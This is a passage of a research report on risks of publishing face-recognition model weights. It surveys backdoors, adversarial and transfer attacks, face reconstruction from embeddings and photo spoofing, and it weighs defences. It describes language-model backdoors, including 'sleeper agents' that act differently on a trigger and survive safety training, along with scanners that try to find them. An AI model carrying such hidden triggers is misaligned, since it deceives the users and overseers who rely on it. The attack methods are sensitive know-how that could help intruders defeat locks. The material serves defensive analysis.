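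Later work has narrowed the gap between these proofs and real models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a backdoor in a deep network can be undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. The proof requires the first layer to be random, untrained and much narrower than the input, and the later layers to roughly preserve distances. The backdoor's key lets its holder find very different inputs with nearly the same output, which in a face model would mean different pictures with nearly the same embedding. Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the cosine construction that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

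Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in common types of pretrained image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. They prove that an inspector can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from the original with random noise added to its weights. The proof does not cover comparison with the unmodified original, so an adopter who can get the original publisher's file could compare the two.

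Attackers are also limited in what they can hide. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who influence a model only through the labels of poisoned data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can learn to recognise it too by running the same training on a similar set. The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggered and normal inputs as the attacker used. A firm would seldom have these before an attack, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide a way to get them.

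### Detection methods and their error rates

Microsoft's scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger of a backdoored language model. Such models tend to reproduce fragments of their poisoned training data when prompted with special markers from their chat template. The scanner ranks pieces of this text by their effect on the model, looking for triggers that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Incomplete triggers often activate the backdoor too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

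*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner also recovered working triggers for most of six models that wrote insecure code. According to AI News, the models included versions of Phi-4, Llama 3 and Gemma. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft has tested the scanner only on language models, so it does not help the lock firm.

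Hughes and colleagues tested other methods on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not the trigger. The best method was a simple search that tried about 24,000 tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three sophisticated methods, which used the model's gradients to construct a trigger, never found the real one.

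The researchers put the trigger on the search list, an advantage that a real defender would lack. A defender can try every single token in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. Many innocent tokens also made the models misbehave. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates changed the label. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false hits by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and its behaviour. They still conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

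Tanveer's scanner examines the weights instead. It labelled four of five altered models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so an adopter learns very little from that label. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, though they might still help a human investigator.

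Face recognition has had less attention. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) tried to work out which accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, triggered a compromised network. The right accessory was among their method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for simply trying the options. The lock firm could do a crude version of this by photographing its staff in assorted glasses and hats and checking whether different people start to match one another, though this would miss any accessory it didn't try.

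### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but adopters can't rely on it. Souly and colleagues continued training some poisoned models on clean text and found that the attack success rate fell slowly. The rate of decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped in some cases but not others. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove a planted behaviour in Anthropic's earlier "sleeper agents" experiments.

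*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while its internal signals are deliberately disturbed. This improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

Pruning, which deletes parts of a network, has had mixed results. Hughes and colleagues hoped that backdoors would occupy a small part of a model, so that pruning would damage them before anything useful. Removing half of the attention heads, which relate words to one another, cut the success rate of one type of backdoor from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by about a quarter. When they removed 90% of the network, a backdoor that made models write negatively became more effective, while the models' test scores fell to the level of guessing.

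The lock firm doesn't retrain its face model at all, so any backdoor in the download will still be there in the finished lock.

### Backdoors in public models

Researchers planted the backdoors in these experiments themselves, and none of the studies reports a criminal hiding one in a public model's weights and using it. Some deliberately backdoored models are on Hugging Face, but their backdoors are disclosed. For example, the "DEPLOYMENT" model has "backdoor" in its name.

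Protect AI's count of 352,000 issues mixes many kinds of problem, though the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* cites it as evidence for structural backdoors. The survey also names an ONNX file called SoccerTwos.

Attackers may prefer easier methods. A password stealer is useful as soon as someone runs it, whereas a backdoored face model is useful only if a manufacturer adopts it and the attacker can find a lock that uses it. The attackers who published malicious GGUF files in November 2026 changed the chat templates, which takes no training. Still, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that public models are free of backdoors. A victim might notice only an occasional wrong answer, and available detectors work mainly on the kinds of backdoor that researchers already know how to build.

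## What attackers gain from having the same model as their target

A face model without a backdoor can still help an intruder. If he works out which model the lock uses, he may be able to download it and gain white-box access. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, doubt that attackers often have this access, since designers seldom release their parameters. That may be true of commercial services, but products built from a model hub use parameters that have already been released.

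### How the weights show what to change

To craft an adversarial example against the lock, the attacker starts with a picture x of himself and tries to make the lock take him for a resident whose embedding is e. He looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise f(x + δ) · e / (‖f(x + δ)‖ ‖e‖), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the face model, and the fraction is the similarity that the lock compares with its threshold τ. The attacker can compute e from any photo of the resident. The limit ε keeps the change too small for a person to notice. Kilany and Mahfouz call this attack impersonation. In obfuscation, the opposite case, the attacker reduces the similarity to his own embedding so that a system fails to recognise him.

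A toy model with four inputs shows why the weights matter. It computes

s = 0.5x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.8x₃ − 0.4x₄

and accepts anyone who scores at least 0.25. A stranger's picture, (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5), scores 0.06. The stranger may change each input by up to 0.1. If he knows the weights, he raises the two inputs with positive weights and lowers the other two. The result, (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), scores 0.26 and gets him in. There are 16 ways to move all four inputs by 0.1, and the other 15 all fail.

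Real pictures contain thousands of values, which makes the attack easier. With 10,000 inputs and weights of similar size, shifting every input by 0.001 in the right direction adds 5 to the score. Random shifts of the same size would typically change it by about 0.05.

Anyone with a deep network's weights can compute a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the similarity. The attacker changes the picture slightly in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Without the weights, the attacker has to estimate these effects by sending pictures to the target. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attacks that took between 4,000 and 300,000 queries, and someone standing at a front door can't make that many attempts.

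### Why an attack on a public model can work on a private one

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input against one model and uses it on another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied companies that copy a public "teacher" model, freeze its first K layers and train the remaining layers into a private "student". The attacker has a picture x and wants the student to confuse it with a target picture t. He solves

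minimise D(T(x′), T(t)), subject to d(x′, x) < P

where T gives the teacher's internal values at layer K, D measures the difference between two sets of those values, and d measures the visible change to the picture. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If x′ and t produce identical values at layer K, the later layers therefore give both pictures the same label, whatever the company has trained them to do. In practice the match is only approximate, because the limit P leaves the attacker little room.

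Wang and colleagues studied "student" models, which are built from a public "teacher" model. One student learned to recognise 65 celebrities from VGG-Face, a teacher trained on 2,622 other people, and reached 98.55% accuracy with only its last layer retrained. They report highly effective attacks on students like this one, with no need for practice queries. They also found ways to identify which teacher a student was built from.

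The lock firm doesn't retrain its model, so an attack made on the downloaded copy doesn't have to transfer to a different model. Fine-tuning every layer would protect the firm less than it might expect. *Renofeation* (2020) found that an attack designed for pretrained models with only the last layer retrained could also deceive models with every layer fine-tuned. Models trained from scratch were much more robust, but often much less accurate.

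The attacker doesn't need to know what the product does, either. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked public encoders, which are models that turn inputs into features. They trained a network to alter pictures so that an encoder would give them nearly the same features as one chosen image. They then tested the altered pictures on classifiers built from that encoder. On average, the classifiers gave the chosen image's label to between 61% and 100% of the altered pictures, depending on the datasets. The encoders were small and trained on CIFAR-10. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) reports a similar risk for public encoders of brain signals, even when the model built on top stays private.

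How often an attack transfers depends heavily on how alike the two models are. In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested a privacy system, built on the face model ArcFace, that replaces people's faces with invented ones. They altered the original pictures so that recognition software might still match the new face to the real person. At a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, this worked 20.1% of the time when they used ArcFace to make the alterations. The rate was 8% to 9% with CosFace and ElasticFace, which arrange embeddings in much the same way as ArcFace. With FaceNet, which measures distance differently, it was 1.7%, about the same as with a network that had never been trained on faces. Without any attack, it was 0.2%.

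How well an attack carries over to a second model also depends on whose faces are in the pictures. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) used a standard gradient attack to stop a model from recognising people. With a generous limit on how much each picture could be changed, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of pictures from two datasets, LFW and FairFace. When they tried it on a second model, it succeeded on 87.6% of the LFW pictures but only 5.3% of the FairFace ones. More than three quarters of the people in LFW are white, as in a typical training set, compared with less than a quarter in FairFace. The two models seem to have learned to represent the faces they saw often in similar ways, and other faces in different ways.

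An attacker can improve the odds of fooling the target by making a picture that fools several stand-in models at once, as *Adv-TGD* (2026) does with three. Occasionally the stand-in is harder to fool than the target. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a physical patch, designed on ArcFace and tested with only ten people, that caused misidentification in about 65% of video frames with ArcFace and more than 90% with FaceNet.

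### Attacks on face-recognition services in 2025 and 2026

Amazon keeps the model behind its Rekognition service secret. A customer sends two images of faces and receives a confidence score from 0 to 100. The default threshold for a match is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes a way to impersonate someone with 100 comparisons. The attacker has the system under attack compare 100 prepared faces with a picture of the target person, and the scores work like distances from 100 landmarks. Well-trained face models arrange people similarly, so the attacker can use the scores to find roughly the same position in an open model. A second network then turns that position, called an embedding, into a picture of a face.

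If embeddings have d numbers and the attacker uses k landmarks, the reconstructed position has an expected similarity to the target of about √(k/d). With 100 landmarks and 512-number embeddings, that is 0.44. Reaching the lock's hypothetical threshold of 0.4 would take about 82 landmarks. The formula assumes that embeddings point in random directions, and real faces were slightly easier.

The budget of 100 does not include a preparation step in which the attacker compares the prepared faces with one another. This takes almost 5,000 comparisons but is done only once for each service. Although the method is presented as working without open-source stand-ins, it still needs a local face model.

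An attacker who has a resident's photo could hold it up to the lock instead. The method is more useful when the picture has to look like somebody else. The researchers turned their own selfies into profile pictures that seemed to show different people, sometimes of another gender, and uploaded them to the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder. The apps compared these pictures with the researchers' live faces and awarded verification badges.

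The attack in *Breaking High Confidence* needs no photo of the target, only scores against the face the system has stored. The researchers chose landmarks that better cover the variety of real faces and built a more accurate network for turning embeddings into pictures. Their attack nearly always passed Amazon's threshold of 99, while an older attack with the same budget almost never did. The faces the new attack produces don't look much like the targets.

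Neither method works on a lock that reveals only whether it opened. Paik and Hwang (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, consider an attacker who gets no scores from the target and has only 5 to 30 attempts. He buys access to the commercial service the target uses, for about $100, and compares public photos with it. From the resulting scores he can reconstruct how the service arranges faces, except for an unknown rotation, which doesn't affect distances. He then picks a few positions, each close to as many people as possible, and generates a face for each position.

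| Attack | Target | Attacker's budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* | Amazon, threshold 80 | No queries (transfer only) | LFW 24–48%, FairFace at most 0.01% |
| Same | Amazon, threshold 80 | 100 scores | LFW 86–91%, FairFace 91–94% |
| Same | Amazon, threshold 99 | 100 scores | LFW 5–6%, FairFace 12–14% |
| *Breaking High Confidence* | Amazon, threshold 99 | 100 scores | 93–97% |
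| Same | Three open models, one false match in a million | 100 scores | 33–89% |
| Paik and Hwang | Amazon, one false match in 10,000 | 30 attempts, no scores | 0.8–1.0% |

Paik and Hwang's rates are for a system with one enrolled person, and the risk rises as more people are enrolled. If the attempts match a share ρ of the population, the chance of matching at least one of N unrelated residents is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ. When the researchers made 30 faces with an open model and tried them on that same model, ρ was 2.07%. That gives an intruder about an 8% chance against a household of four and about an 88% chance against a block of flats with 100 residents. With 30 ordinary strangers' faces, the chances would be about 1% and 26%. The block of flats is therefore at risk even if nobody attacks its model, and a limit on failed attempts would help against both kinds of attempt.

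In all the experiments in the table, the researchers submitted picture files directly. At a real door, the attacker would have to show a print or a screen to the camera, and printing may stop the attack from working.

### Privacy risks to people in the data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. Models often respond slightly differently to examples they trained on, for instance with more confidence. Hintersdorf and Struppek give the example of a hospital that trains a cancer predictor on its patients. Anyone who can show that a woman's record was in the training set learns that she was a patient there and may have had cancer. Public weights make this easier because the attacker can look at the network's internal values as well as its output. Hintersdorf and Struppek give no success rates, so it is hard to say how much easier.

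For the lock, this risk falls on the strangers whose photos the publisher collected. The residents' photos were never in the training set, but the lock stores their embeddings, and these lists of 512 numbers are less anonymous than they look. If the encoder is public, a thief can run millions of public photos through it, record each photo with its embedding, and train a second network to reconstruct faces from embeddings. He may not need to train one, because tools for this already exist. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes Arc2Face, which generates faces directly from ArcFace embeddings.

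*Breaking High Confidence* lists results for earlier methods of this kind. At a threshold of one false match in 1,000, methods with full access to the encoder produced an accepted face about 95% to 96% of the time. Several methods that could only send pictures and collect embeddings scored between 94% and 98%. The tests differed in other ways, but they suggest that an attacker needs plenty of examples from the encoder more than its weights. With a public encoder, an attacker can generate those examples for free and without being monitored.

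A resident can't change her face after a leak as she would a password, and a reconstruction of it may also fool systems that use other face models. *LBFTI* (2026) counts a reconstruction as fully successful only if it also passes a face model that wasn't used to train the reconstruction network.

Encrypting or transforming the embeddings can help, but some schemes are weaker than they appear. A fuzzy extractor derives a stable secret from measurements that vary slightly, such as different photos of the same face. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) presents an attack that rebuilds faces from leaked values produced by existing fuzzy extractors.

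### Whether publishing weights makes products less safe

The case against publication has five premises:

1. Publishing weights gives attackers white-box access to the model.
2. White-box access makes attacks cheaper or more successful.
3. Those attacks also work on products built from the model.
4. Without publication, attackers would have no substitute that works nearly as well.
5. Publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

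Nobody disputes the point about access, although an attacker also has to find out which model a product uses. The gap between 99.8% and 5.3% on FairFace is good evidence that access helps, at least for small changes to a picture. It helps less when a system gives out scores. With 100 scores per person, the attack in *Breaking High Confidence* succeeded 76.8% of the time against the model the attacker was using and 89.3% of the time against one of the others.

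Attacks clearly carry over to a product that uses the public model unchanged. Evidence suggests they also carry over to fine-tuned products, but it is less complete because most of it comes from small image classifiers.

The claim about substitutes is the weakest. Amazon never published its face model, and researchers still beat its strictest recommended threshold more than nine times in ten. A 2019 talk, *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, had already warned that keeping models in the cloud can give a "(false) sense of security". These attackers used open face models as stand-ins, so publishing some models endangers the closed ones. That is a reason for all publishers to withhold their models together, but a single publisher who withholds a face model today protects very little, because attackers can use the others or train their own on public photos.

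Attackers still benefit from having the exact model when the target gives out no scores. In Paik and Hwang's tests, a set of 30 faces matched 2.07% of people on the model it came from, 1.1% to 1.4% on three other open models, and 0.5% on Amazon's. Buying access to Amazon's service raised the Amazon figure to 0.8%.

Supporters of openness also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle is a good reason not to rely on secret weights, particularly in a face-recognition lock, which any buyer can take apart to try to copy the model. But it doesn't show that publishing a model is harmless. Ordinary face models lack both properties that let cryptographers publish a cipher, which are resistance to attackers who have studied it and a key that can be replaced if it leaks.

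The strongest reply is that defenders can use the weights too. The lock firm could run a gradient attack on its own model to find how small a change lets a stranger in, which a customer of a closed service can't do directly. It could also harden the model. Rosberg and colleagues fine-tuned ArcFace on attacked pictures, which they found reduced leaks from distortions such as artificial fog and snow, while a simple filter weakened finer noise. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents a method meant to harden a public encoder once for many uses. Kilany and Mahfouz caution that models trained to resist some attacks often remain vulnerable to others.

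Some defences work by making a product less like the public models. Wang and colleagues protected student models by pushing their internal values away from the teacher model's. In *Breaking High Confidence*, a model designed to stay accurate at stricter thresholds cut the attack's success rate to 0.13%, although the attacker might do better with a substitute model trained the same way.

It is not settled whether all this outweighs the help to attackers. Hintersdorf and Struppek believe that the benefits of publishing large models outweigh the drawbacks, but they are thinking mainly of language and image-generation models, and they measure neither the benefits nor the drawbacks. For a face lock, much depends on the firm that adopts the model. An attacker can use the public weights whatever the firm does, while the firm gains only if its staff run the tests and retrain the model. Retraining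 may be difficult for the firm, because it chose a downloaded model for lack of a training budget.

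## Face recognition without presentation attack detection

An intruder who has a photo of a resident may not need the face model's weights, because he can print the photo and hold it up to the lock. This is a presentation attack, in which someone shows a biometric sensor a photo, screen, mask or other object to interfere with recognition. Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues (2021) note in *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* that such attacks require little information about the system, and that social media supply plenty of photos. The lock lacks presentation attack detection (PAD), which is often called liveness detection or anti-spoofing.

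### Why a good matcher accepts a good photo

A face-recognition model, or matcher, has to recognise a person in different lighting and through cameras of different quality. It is trained to represent all pictures of one person similarly, so it learns to ignore whatever varies between them, such as lighting, colour and sharpness.

Printing a face changes it in much the same ways as a poor camera does. The print loses some detail, shifts the colours and may add a reflection. A model that recognises faces in poor camera images will therefore probably recognise them in prints too. Training also doesn't teach the model to reject flat pictures, because all its training examples were flat pictures.

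The model was trained to identify whose face is in an image, so a high score for a good photo of a resident is correct.

### How often systems accept photos, masks and T-shirts

Researchers measure this risk with the IAPAR, the share of impostor presentation attacks that a complete biometric system accepts. In a system without PAD, the IAPAR is how often the artefact matches the person it imitates. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) collects results from seven earlier studies and adds new tests of T-shirts with faces printed on them. The table shows a selection of these results.

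| Attack | System | Attacks accepted | False-match rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints and replays | VeriLook (commercial) | 100% | 0.01% |
| Prints and replays | FaceNet | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Prints and replays | LightCNN | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Prints and replays | VGG-Face | 92.7% | 0.1% |
| Prints and replays | ROC-SDK (commercial) | 84.5% | 0.1% |
| Prints and replays | Inter-Session Variability | 36.1% | 0.1% |
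| 3D masks | Four older methods | 65.7–97.6% | Equal to the false-rejection rate |
| Silicone masks | Two commercial systems | 14.3% and 16.8% | 0.1% |
| Printed T-shirts | ArcFace | 92.7–98.9% | 0.1% |
| Printed T-shirts | A commercial system | 96.7–99.6% | 0.1% |

A replay is a photo or video shown on a screen. Seven of the ten print-and-replay results in the collection are above 90%. A later review, *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026), also gives an IAPAR above 90% for prints and replays, with a few exceptions. It isn't independent confirmation, because it covers the same studies and shares several authors.

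The biggest exception is Inter-Session Variability, an older statistical method that accepted only 36.1% of attacks but also rejected many genuine users at the same threshold. In another study, with a different threshold and data, it accepted 92.6% of attacks. Both reviews suggest that systems which recognise genuine faces better are also easier to fool with artefacts. This is consistent with how developers train them, but the comparison covers few systems.

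Silicone masks did much worse than paper. The tests used custom masks of eight people, and the two commercial systems stopped them at a stricter threshold, with one false match in 10,000. At that false-match rate, VeriLook accepted every high-quality print and replay. This is probably because a photo reproduces its subject's features exactly, while a mask maker has to approximate them. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues expect realistic masks to be more likely to succeed than photos, but in systems with PAD, where a mask's solid shape helps. The lock has no PAD, so an attacker would do better with a print, which is also cheaper.

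For the T-shirt tests, the researchers generated 100 artificial faces, printed each on a white shirt and had eight people wear them in eight poses. The lower acceptance rates in the table are for an attacker who has a picture of the target other than the enrolled one, and the higher rates are for one who has the enrolled picture.

These rates assume that the system uses the face on the shirt. Three face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time, but they usually found the wearer's real face as well. When wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face only 7.6% of the time on average. The lock firm has to decide what its program does when two faces appear. If the program compares both faces with those of the residents, the wearer doesn't need to cover their real face.

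More specialised attacks can also survive printing, such as "master faces", which are artificial faces made to match many people at once. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, printed two master faces on plain and photo paper, showed them on a laptop, and photographed the results with two cameras. In 19 of 24 cases, including all eight on plain paper, the photographed version still matched more people than an ordinary face does. However, the thresholds were so loose that an ordinary face already matched about one person in ten, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect can survive printing than that it threatens a well-configured lock.

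### Ghost Attack

In October 2026, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's ghost, a theatre trick from the 19th century. They placed a sheet of glass at 45 degrees between a camera and a face, with a tablet lying flat below it. The glass reflected a second face from the tablet towards the camera, which recorded a mixture of the two:

captured picture = (1 − R) · real face + R · reflected face

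R is the share of light the glass reflects, about 9% in this setup. If both faces are equally bright, the reflected one is barely visible. If the tablet is ten times as bright as the real face, the two contribute about equally (0.90 from the tablet and 0.91 from the real face).

The researchers made videos with 100 identities and tested them on five open matchers. The table gives results at a threshold that allows one false match in 100.

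| Matcher | Frames accepted as someone else | Frames accepted as the reflected person | Videos with at least one accepted frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.04% | 0% | 2 of 100 |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% | 2.8% | 19 of 100 |
| AdaFace | 5.5% | 5.5% | 22 of 100 |
| buffalo_l (InsightFace) | 7.3% | 7.3% | 27 of 100 |
| ArcFace | 13.7% | 0% | 81 of 100 |

ArcFace never accepted the mixture as the person on the tablet, although it looks the most vulnerable in the table. Nearly all of its errors were matches with a third person, which would help an intruder only if that person were authorised to open the door. The last column applies to a lock that checks every frame and opens at the first match. A lock that required several matching frames in a row would be harder to fool. MagFace was the most resistant, but it also failed to recognise 14.8% of faces when there was no ghost.

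The researchers used photos on a laptop screen as the "real" faces so that the experiment would be easy to repeat. When the tablet's reflection was absent, AdaFace, ArcFace and buffalo_l recognised the person on the laptop every time. A picture on a screen was therefore enough to fool all three matchers, at least when the enrolled image was the same photo. Against a lock without PAD, the ghost is more complicated than showing a photo on a screen and works less well.

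The ghost attack's supposed advantage is against presentation attack detection (PAD), since the attacker's own live face stays in view. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested three detectors, set to reject 1% of genuine faces. With the ghost at full strength, between 79.5% and 94.5% of frames passed as live. But even without a ghost, between 89.8% and 95% of frames passed, although they showed a laptop screen, which a working detector should have rejected. It is still an open question whether a ghost over a live face would get past a detector that does catch screens.

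### How presentation attack detection works

Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe several sources of evidence that a PAD system can use.

Texture is the most convenient cue for detecting a printed or on-screen face, because one ordinary picture may be enough. Printing loses fine skin detail, and a screen's pixel grid can interfere with the camera's to produce wavy moiré patterns. Older detectors computed statistics over small groups of neighbouring pixels, while newer ones are neural networks that learn the differences from examples. Both need sharp, well-lit pictures, which a camera above a front door often can't get at night.

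Depth data helps distinguish a real face from a flat print because parts of a face, such as the nose, are closer to the camera than others. One method from Ibsen et al. (2022) needs no training. It locates 468 points on the face, reads the distance to each from a depth camera, and calculates how much the distances vary. The difference in variation between a real face and a fake is smaller for a curved print or a shirt stretched over an object, and a 3D mask largely removes it.

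A detector can look for signs of life, such as blinking, changes of expression or the slight change in skin colour with each heartbeat. It can also compare the movement of the face with that of the background. When someone waves a tablet in front of a camera, the face and background on the screen move together, whereas a real head moves independently of the wall behind it. A still photo doesn't blink, but attackers have cut out the eyes of a photo and looked through the holes, and a replayed video can show the person blinking.

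In challenge and response, the system prompts the user to do something unpredictable, such as look left or say a certain word. An ordinary recording can't respond to the prompt. The check takes time and requires cooperation, which may annoy residents carrying shopping.

Extra sensors tend to detect attacks well. A thermal camera can show whether a face is warm, and near-infrared light reflects differently from skin than from many artificial materials. But these sensors add to the price of every lock, so most research has gone into software that works with an existing camera. The lock firm would probably prefer software too, because the firm could add it to locks already on people's doors.

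### Error rates and the door lock

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test PAD and report the results. A tester presents attacks and genuine faces to the detector, then measures two error rates. The APCER is the share of attacks that PAD passes as genuine, and the BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that it rejects as attacks. Moving the detector's threshold to lower one rate raises the other, so neither rate is very informative alone. Researchers often fix the APCER at 5% or 10% and report the resulting BPCER.

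The overall error rate also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Suppose a detector misses 1% of prints and 40% of masks. If 95% of the test attacks are prints and the rest are masks, it misses about 3% overall, which hides its weakness against masks. Testers can avoid this by reporting the error rate for each kind of artefact separately. A vendor's statement that a product was "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" is therefore of little use without the error rates and a list of the attacks.

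For the lock, suppose that 90% of photo attacks match a resident, that the matcher wrongly rejects 2% of genuine attempts, and that the firm adds PAD with an APCER and a BPCER of 5% each. The lock opens only if both checks pass. If their errors are independent:

photo attacks that succeed = 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5%

genuine attempts that fail = 1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 6.9%

Presentation attack detection (PAD) cuts successful attacks to a twentieth, but more than triples how often the lock refuses a resident. In a household that opens the door 16 times a day, that would be about once a day, compared with once every three days without PAD.

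The two checks are probably not independent, because a sharp, well-lit print may fool both, but this makes little difference here. Even if every photo that got past PAD also matched, only 5% of attacks would succeed. Between 5% and 7% of genuine attempts would fail, depending on whether the same attempts tend to fail both checks.

Repeated attempts matter more, because an intruder with three independent tries would get in 13% of the time, while a resident would fail all three only about once in 3,000. In practice, tries are not independent. The same photo under the same lamp will often get the same result, so an intruder gains less from retrying, but a resident whose porch light is broken may fail all evening.

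### Unfamiliar cameras and unfamiliar attacks

An APCER of 5% is realistic only if the detector works as well in deployment as it did in the laboratory. In *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (July 2026), Lorenz, George and Marcel tested how well PAD carries over from one dataset to another. They took 24 pretrained vision networks, left their weights unchanged, and trained one small layer on top of each to separate genuine faces from attacks. They also tested two specialised PAD models.

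The researchers used four public datasets, each containing print and replay attacks. They trained on one dataset at a time, set the threshold on that dataset, and tested on all four. The table shows the average of APCER and BPCER for four of the models, where guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B, a general vision network | 1.6% | 32.0% |
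| CLIP ViT-B/32, a much smaller one | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| FSFM-FAS, specialised in PAD | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| DeepPixBiS, specialised in PAD | 3.4% | 43.1% |

When Lorenz and colleagues trained DeepPixBiS on the Replay-Attack dataset, it made no errors on that dataset. On the other three datasets its error was between 47% and 61%, close to chance. Those datasets contained familiar kinds of attack, but the cameras, lighting and screens were different. A network trained on one dataset can do well by learning how a particular tablet looks through a particular laboratory's camera, which doesn't help it detect attacks recorded with other equipment.

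If the lock's detector had an APCER and a BPCER of 32%, about 29% of photo attacks would succeed and 33% of genuine attempts would fail. Residents would probably make the firm turn PAD off long before anyone attacked the lock.

That is a pessimistic case. Training on several datasets usually exposes a detector to more cameras, and Lorenz and colleagues cite work in which adapting the whole network and adding examples designed for PAD substantially reduced errors on the same four datasets. The firm could also record genuine faces and attacks with its own camera. Using a larger model is clearly not enough by itself, since InternViT-6B has about 60 times as many parameters as CLIP ViT-B/32 and did no better on unfamiliar data.

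Detectors can also fail on kinds of attack that were missing from their training data. In a 2022 paper, Ibsen and colleagues trained two published detectors on a dataset with ten types of attack, including prints, masks and make-up, but no T-shirts printed with faces. When set to let through 5% of the T-shirts, the detectors rejected 63% to 72% of genuine faces. The depth measurement, which needs no training, rejected 34%. Combining it with a detector trained only on genuine faces reduced this to 18.5%.

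Other tests of unseen attacks have gone better. The same paper cites a method that averaged 6.7% error when its developers left each type of attack out of training in turn. Error rates depend heavily on how closely a new attack resembles the ones used in training.

Ibsen, Ide and colleagues found a simple way to detect the T-shirt attacks. A real face is at the top of a person's body, while a printed one is on the chest, so their program finds the person and the face in the full picture and measures the vertical distance between the tops of the two. This separated all 1,608 T-shirt attacks from 152 genuine presentations. The pictures each showed one person against a plain white background, so the program could make mistakes on a busy street. The researchers also acknowledge that someone could hold the shirt up in front of his face, which would make it an ordinary print attack.

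### What open libraries include

DeepFace, a popular Python library that wraps many face models, includes presentation attack detection but leaves it off by default. Developers turn it on by setting `anti_spoofing` to True, according to the library's README. In the tutorial *Face Anti-Spoofing for Facial Recognition In Python*, DeepFace with default settings identified Mark Zuckerberg from a printed photo shown to a webcam. With the option on, it marked the photo as a spoof.

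The developer has to set the option in each call. With the option set, the function that searches a database for a face, for example, checks the new picture but not the pictures already in the database. The detector also needs PyTorch, which DeepFace doesn't require for its other features. Anyone who uses DeepFace's ready-made container has to add PyTorch before using the detector.

InsightFace, which publishes the buffalo_l model, treats PAD as an add-on. The company states in its guide to the feature that liveness is "disabled by default" and that installing the model file does not enable it. Once enabled, it has two modes. In normal mode, a face that fails the check gets no embedding, so the lock would have nothing to compare. In observe mode, recognition continues and the program only receives the liveness result. A firm that chose observe mode for a trial and forgot to change it would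 detect attacks without blocking them.

InsightFace's server has a separate setting for presentation attack detection during enrolment, which is also off by default. If it stays off, someone with access to the enrolment process could register a face from a printed photo, even if the system checks for printed photos at the door.

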